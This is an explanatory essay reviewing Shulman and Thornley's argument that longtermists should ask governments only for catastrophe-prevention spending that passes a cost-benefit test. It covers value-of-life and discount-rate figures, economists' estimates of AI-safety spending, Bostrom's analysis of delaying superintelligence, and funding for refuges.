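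The choice of threshold matters because Shulman and Thornley count only the minimum number of deaths. With a threshold of 1 billion deaths instead of 5 billion, each American's chance of dying in a catastrophe would be at least 1/9 instead of 5/9, and cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $129 billion. To break even, the suite of interventions would have to cut the risk by 0.31 percentage points. It might do so, since disasters that kill a billion people are more likely than disasters that kill 5 billion, which leaves more risk to remove. But nobody has shown that the cut would be five times as large as it is with the higher threshold. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, because a disaster kills the same number of people however catastrophe is defined, but the risk reduction needed to break even in the main calculation depends partly on the definition.

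### The sum under today's rules

The Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The table gives the suite's benefits under the old and new values of a statistical life, with the ratio of each benefit to $400 billion in brackets.

| VSL and discount rate | 0.1pp cut | 0.5pp cut |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million, 7% | $0.65 trillion (1.6) | $3.2 trillion (8) |
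| $11.8 million, 3% | $1.6 trillion (4.0) | $8.05 trillion (20) |
| $14.2 million, 7% | $1.3 trillion (3.3) | $6.6 trillion (17) |
| $14.2 million, 3% | $1.9 trillion (4.8) | $9.7 trillion (24) |

Inflation offsets part of the increase since 2021. Consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth over the same period, so the suite would cost more too.

The paper's discount rates, 3% and 7%, were going out of date when it first appeared but have since been restored. In November 2023 the White House budget office, OMB, issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. It replaced the two rates with a single rate of 2%, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data. OMB rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and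 Final Circular A-4*.

The suite is mostly spending, though, and a different circular covers federal programmes. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also revoked that circular's 2023 edition and reinstated the 1992 edition, whose standard rate is 7%. OMB updates some other rates every year, but under its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) they do not apply to cost-benefit analysis of public investment. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% cuts the present value of a benefit that arrives in ten years by 38%. The highest discount rate in the paper is now the official one, and the suite still passes the cost-benefit test at that rate if it achieves the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk.

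In February 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that valued preventing the death of anyone under 18 at twice the adult figure. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi's complaint that the approach had "no sound rationale". Future rules will use one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Shulman and Thornley never used the doubled value, which would have raised the suite's benefits by about a fifth, since about a fifth of Americans are under 18.

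### Economists on AI risk

Charles Jones's argument for spending on AI safety resembles the paper's but recommends far larger sums. The US gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones models a person who can give up some consumption now to lower a one-time risk of extinction. For a rough answer, he multiplies the effectiveness of spending (a 1% increase lowers the risk by 0.01% of itself), the size of the risk, and the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption:

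$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%\text{ of GDP}$$

In his full baseline, spending can eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and the best level is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

Jones's January 2025 draft seems to contain an error that inflates these shares. With GDP at $85,000 a head, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. Eliminating half of a 1% risk is worth only $50,000 at Jones's $10 million per life, so people would be paying more than the safety could be worth to them. Jones appears to count ten years of the spending's effects but only one year of its cost. Correcting this would bring the rough answer down to about 0.18% of GDP, or some $55 billion a year. That is not far from the $40 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley would spend on all three risks, and still far more than the government spends on AI safety now.

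Jones's more general point still holds. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that people don't need to think doom is 90% likely to act, and that even a 1% risk justifies action on an economically large scale. But he also finds that spending nothing can be best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley face the same uncertainty about how much spending would reduce the risk, and they assume a reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

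The economist Justin Wolfers took the argument to a wider audience in September 2026 with "How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?", a column in *Behind Every Number is a Person* (Wolfers 2026). He writes that Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save about 5,000 lives valued at $10 million each, a benefit of $50 billion, and that nobody considers this spending an attack on driving. He then uses Jones's figure of 1% of GDP, more than $300 billion a year, for AI safety. The analogy explains well why people pay for protection they may never need, but it is a weaker guide to how much they should pay, because engineers know roughly how many lives airbags save, while the benefit of AI safety spending is much less certain.

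### Spending money and slowing down

In a follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) accepts that guardrails might cost investors trillions, but argues that this is small beside stakes in the quadrillions or quintillions. Quadrillions is about right, since 330 million American lives at $14.2 million each come to $4.7 quadrillion. But he puts the gains from AI, including longer and healthier lives, on the same scale, and delaying AI would delay them too.

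The legal scholar John McGinnis uses cost-benefit reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion from Wolfers, arguing against regulating AI because people would forgo some of its benefits. Earlier work by Jones shows how much such benefits can matter. Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. If they value extra income only moderately, the answer is 2% or less, because the additional consumption is not worth a greater risk of death. If AI also halved death rates, even these people should accept a risk of about 25%.

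Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't answer McGinnis, because it counts the money spent but not the harm from slower progress. Their $10 billion for AI includes nothing for medicines that arrive late. That omission is reasonable for research, but not for a rule that holds AI back. Good safety research might even let companies deploy AI sooner. About 3 million Americans die each year, so if AI really would halve death rates, a six-week delay would lead to about as many deaths as the entire suite is expected to prevent on the cautious estimate. (Many of those people would be old, so the loss in years of life would be smaller.) A government that wanted to slow AI down would have to weigh those deaths against the catastrophes it hoped to avoid.

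## Why the authors ask longtermists to accept a cost-benefit limit

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to ask governments to fund every measure against global catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future, and to ask for nothing beyond that. They reject the strategy, which some longtermists might favor, of first getting governments to do what cost-benefit analysis supports and then arguing for more.

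### Does longtermism demand too much?

Shulman and Thornley say the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots", because a government that followed it would have reason to pay almost any price for tiny reductions in existential risk. It could pay researchers high salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a slight risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for all this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on Social Security, many kinds of medical care, and parks.

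Toby Ord disagreed in the Forum discussion where he also questioned the paper's numbers. He argued that someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still accept limits on what a government may force some people to give up for others. People who think that race and birthplace make no difference to a person's worth usually accept such limits. Ord added that some people have reasons to dread extinction that don't depend on the number of future lives. They may feel that their generation must not be the one to break a chain of 10,000 generations.

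Ord also doubted that any serious longtermist proposal goes too far. *The Precipice* suggests that the world raise its spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from under a thousandth of a percent of world output, and perhaps to 1% in the long run. By Ord's reckoning the suite would cost about 2% of one year's American GDP, which is 0.2% a year when spread over the decade. The long-run target is therefore about five times as demanding, but it would hardly mean closing hospitals to dig shelters. (Jim Holt, reviewing the book for the *New York Times*, wondered whether such moderation is consistent with Ord's principles. Ord thinks it is.)

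Thornley replied that he and Shulman were criticising only the argument from the size of the future population, and agreed that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot. He objects that officials can't use those other arguments to work out how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy. Cost-benefit analysis does provide such a threshold, which is an advantage, but governments often manage without one. Legislatures, for example, settle defence budgets every year without agreeing on a price for a unit of security. The overshoot objection is therefore a good reason for governments not to adopt the population argument wholesale, but it doesn't show that a cost-benefit test sets the right limit on spending.

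### What "democratically unacceptable" means

Shulman and Thornley call a policy democratically unacceptable if a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. They think a strong longtermist policy would be unacceptable in this sense because a government that tried it would lose most citizens' support. They also say such policies face clear moral objections.

In the 2023 version, they applied those moral objections to "pursuing" unacceptable policies. One reader pointed out that this seemed to condemn campaigning for any unpopular reform. Today's electorate would not accept closing factory farms, but vegans do nothing wrong by arguing for it, since it would happen only if they persuaded people to accept it. Thornley answered that the objection was to governments imposing such policies, not to citizens advocating them, and the current text is worded accordingly.

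Ord thought Shulman and Thornley were still conflating the claim that a policy is infeasible with the claim that it is wrong. He argued that voters elect representatives partly for their judgement, and that people admire leaders who act ahead of public opinion, as some did in ending slavery. He accepted that longtermists who ask for too much may get less than if they had asked for something modest, and proposed the term "democratically infeasible". Thornley kept "unacceptable" because he thinks imposing burdens far beyond what citizens are willing to pay would also be wrong.

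Ord then gave the example of a government that spends $10 million on a safety measure that saves a tenth of a statistical life. That is $100 million per life, more than eight times the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, yet wasteful safety rules like this are common and nobody calls them undemocratic. Thornley agreed, and said that a policy is undemocratic only if its cost exceeds citizens' willingness to pay by both a large factor and a large absolute amount.

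This concession weakens the democratic argument quite a lot. Suppose a $2 billion shelter programme, costing each American about $6, fails the cost-benefit test. A government could still easily adopt and maintain it. Longtermists who care about democratic acceptability could therefore ask for it, so a strict limit needs some other defence.

Shulman and Thornley admit that getting even a cost-benefit policy adopted would take work. People struggle to grasp the scale of a global catastrophe, and although nearly everyone would gain from a safer world, few would gain enough to spend time lobbying for one. A reader who had spent years promoting cost-effective risk policy in Britain expected officials to be fairly open to fixing inconsistent procedures but more reluctant to accept large new spending or outside oversight. The reader was coming to prefer campaigns on specific dangers such as pandemics.

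### How much safety the limit gives up

Shulman and Thornley expect a cost-benefit policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would. Both policies would include many of the same measures. AI safety research and pandemic defences save the lives of people alive today at low cost, and most longtermists also give them high priority.

The two policies would differ only slightly. A strong longtermist government would probably move some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics, since Ord thinks few nuclear wars would permanently end humanity's prospects. It would also fund measures against AI and pandemics that are too expensive to pass a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley think these extra measures would add little, partly because the best measures would already have funding and partly because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove.

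Shulman and Thornley illustrate the second reason with invented numbers. In their example, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory would halve the second.

| Measures in place | Chance of an outbreak | Chance that an outbreak is existential | Existential risk |
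|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Safer research | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Observatory | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Both | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever comes second removes only 0.25.

The example shows why you can't add up the benefits of separate measures, but it only weakly supports "almost as much". A government that skips the second measure faces twice the existential risk of one that buys both. If the expected future population is 10 trillion, reducing that risk by 0.25 percentage points saves 25 billion lives in expectation, and a strong longtermist would pay a great deal for that.

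The claim therefore depends on the other reason, that measures failing a cost-benefit test are much worse at reducing existential risk than those that pass. This is plausible, but Shulman and Thornley argue for it without measuring it. They plot some measures on a graph of lives saved per dollar against existential risk reduced per dollar, but say the positions are provisional and the graph is not to scale. Ord suspected the gap would be larger than they think, because a government that tested each extra billion separately would stop short of buying the whole suite. If the observatory failed such a test, the cost-benefit policy would lose one of the measures Shulman and Thornley consider most promising against existential risk.

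Cooperation between countries would narrow the gap. Replacing fossil fuels may cost any single country more than it gains, but still be worthwhile for a group that splits the cost. Shulman and Thornley count the switch as protection against existential catastrophe too, because severe climate change could lead to conflict and leave humanity less able to survive other disasters.

### Slowing AI down

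For AI, the two policies agree much better about research than about delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want AI far more capable than humans, if they care only about their own lives. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without it, and about 1,400 years if it goes well and medicine conquers ageing. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching gives them a longer expected life than never launching whenever

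$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 97\%$$

If AI would add only 20 years of life, the threshold falls to 33%. A standard cost-benefit test would also set the threshold below 97%, because it discounts the extra centuries. With the government's 7% discount rate, Bostrom's simple model gives a threshold of about 26%.

Few people want to ban such AI forever, so the more useful question is how long to wait while safety research makes it less dangerous. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. He favours moving quickly until the AI exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers will learn most about its safety once they can study it directly.

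A strong longtermist would delay AI much longer than someone who counts only people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay is good for people now alive only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by at least about 0.8 percentage points. If 10 trillion future lives count as well, a reduction of 1 in 160,000 is enough, which is less than a thousandth as large. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if future generations count fully and the delays make extinction less likely. The earlier essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more.

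Bostrom warns at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis leaves out other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still reads the essay as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the essay, Bostrom argued that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. Another critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction so long as everybody now alive has a good life. Bostrom answered that his earlier papers, which counted future generations fully, had started from a view even further from how governments decide, and that it is worth working out what follows from each position.

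The delays that AI companies have proposed are short enough that this disagreement may not matter yet. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and opposed a general pause. Bostrom has in mind a pause at a different stage, also lasting months or a few years. Somebody who cares only about people now alive could support delays of that length, but not a delay of several decades unless the risk is extreme. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, think catastrophe is almost certain. If they are right, people now alive have enough reason to support a ban.

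### Paying for refuges

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for measures that would do little for people now alive but a lot for humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a large shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. A refuge would save only a small fraction of the people alive at the time, so it looks like a poor way to save lives on an ordinary cost-benefit test.

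Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund refuges on the basis of citizens' altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP), which is what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The idea comes from a 2017 article by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein. People care about wilderness, animals, foreigners and future generations, and are worse off when a policy violates those commitments. Posner and Sunstein argue that regulators should measure this loss by what people would pay to avoid it, and include it in cost-benefit analysis.

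American agencies have occasionally counted what people would pay for things they don't use themselves. When the Justice Department wrote rules on access to public buildings, it noted that the benefits would exceed the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs would each pay only pennies for other people's access. A federal appeals court also struck down an Interior Department measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on the existence of pristine wilderness.

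One objection is that people who care about others' benefits also care about others' costs, so the two should cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't have to pay for the refuges we build. Another objection is that moral causes should be left to charities. They answer that many people will contribute only if they know that others are contributing too, and a government, unlike a charity, can guarantee this.

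The sums involved are small. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend

$$330\text{ million} \times \$5 = \$1.65\text{ billion a year}$$

which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. A Forum reader thought $1 billion would already achieve a lot. Another noted that some refuges might partly pay for themselves in present lives, since preparing an island as a refuge also protects everyone who lives there.

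Nobody has shown that Americans would pay the $5. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, who asked people whether human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Only 23% thought so without prompting. The figure was 50% among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. This suggests that many people haven't thought about the question and might be open to longtermist arguments. But agreeing with a moral judgement requires no sacrifice, and the 77% figure depends on assuming a very good future. The growth of environmentalism, which they also mention, is probably better evidence, because environmentalists have persuaded people to make sacrifices for future generations.

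Counting citizens' altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP) also makes the limit much less strict than it first appears. If longtermists persuaded everybody, every policy they wanted would pass the test. Shulman and Thornley only rule out getting the government to act on longtermist values before citizens share them.

### A promise that others can trust

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept this limit in private as well as in public, and to keep to it even after the government has funded everything that passes a cost-benefit test. They think longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and they also make a strategic argument. Longtermists are willing to lobby for a safer world, which few other people have reason to do, and everyone would benefit. But if other people worry that influential longtermists would burden the present for the sake of the distant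 future, they may shut longtermists out, and both present and future people will be less safe.

In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley compare the longtermist's position to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in the desert, and a stranger will drive you home if you promise a reward on arrival. You are a hopeless liar, and you know that once you are home you will have no selfish reason to pay. The driver can see this and leaves you there. Someone who really would pay gets the ride and ends up better off. Longtermists likewise stand to gain political influence now in return for restraint later, and one who secretly plans to push for more is like a traveller who doesn't intend to pay.

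The comparison with Parfit's hitchhiker explains why a sincere promise could be in longtermists' own interest, but they would find it harder to make one than he does. Voters can't tell what the members of a loose movement really intend, and nobody can promise on behalf of them all. The longtermists whom voters have most reason to fear, those who believe that trillions of lives are at stake, are also the hardest to believe, because they have a far stronger motive for breaking the promise than a hitchhiker who would save a little money.

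Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists build a reputation for cooperation and help write the limit into executive orders, regulations and statutes. Legal rules would help because they don't depend on anybody's sincerity, but governments can rewrite them, as they recently did with the discount rate. It isn't clear whether a longtermist who lobbied for a lower rate would be breaking the promise. At a 7% rate, averting a death in fifty years counts for about 3% as much as averting one today. At 2% it counts for about 37% as much, so lowering the rate could achieve much of what the promise is supposed to rule out.

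The limit applies only to the policies longtermists ask for. Ord worried that cost-benefit arguments bore or even repel voters and politicians, while appeals to future generations can inspire them. Thornley replied that longtermists may use whatever arguments help, provided the policy would pass a cost-benefit test. Ord concluded that their views were fairly close.

### How others have received the argument

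One Forum commenter thought the paper gave good advice about which government policies to support but little about where an individual should donate. On the cautious estimate, the suite would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation for $400 billion, or $80,000 per life. That is cheap by the standards of American regulators, but the charities that GiveWell recommends save lives for far less. The commenter also thought that effective altruists had invited criticism by failing to separate advice to donors from proposals for governments.

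Another commenter had reached a similar conclusion in work on national risk assessments, in which governments rank the dangers facing their countries. The commenter treats existential risk as an extreme case of the cost-effectiveness analysis already common in healthcare, and proposes letting the public change assumptions such as the discount rate and the time horizon to see how the ranking of risks changes. This could also be a practical way to find out how much people will pay for the future.

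*Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, a Forum review of the whole Oxford volume, was less favourable. The reviewer looked for new ideas that might change what longtermist organisations do, found surprisingly few, and suspected that such books exist mainly to make longtermism respectable as an academic subject. Many of the best essays, including Shulman and Thornley's, had already appeared as working papers or forum posts.

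The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) became law on 23 December 2022, as part of a much larger act. In the paper they posted three months later, Shulman and Thornley describe the measure as a promising bill that had cleared committee. A reader told them it had become law, but the 2025 revision still calls it a bill.

The bill they describe would have made the president responsible for assessing the risks. The current US Code gives the job to the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, who must send Congress a detailed assessment, including expert estimates, within a year and then every ten years. According to PolicyRisk, the assessment covers threats including nuclear war, severe pandemics and emerging technologies. Official estimates of these risks would provide one of the numbers needed for a cost-benefit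 test, although ten years is a long gap between updates on AI.
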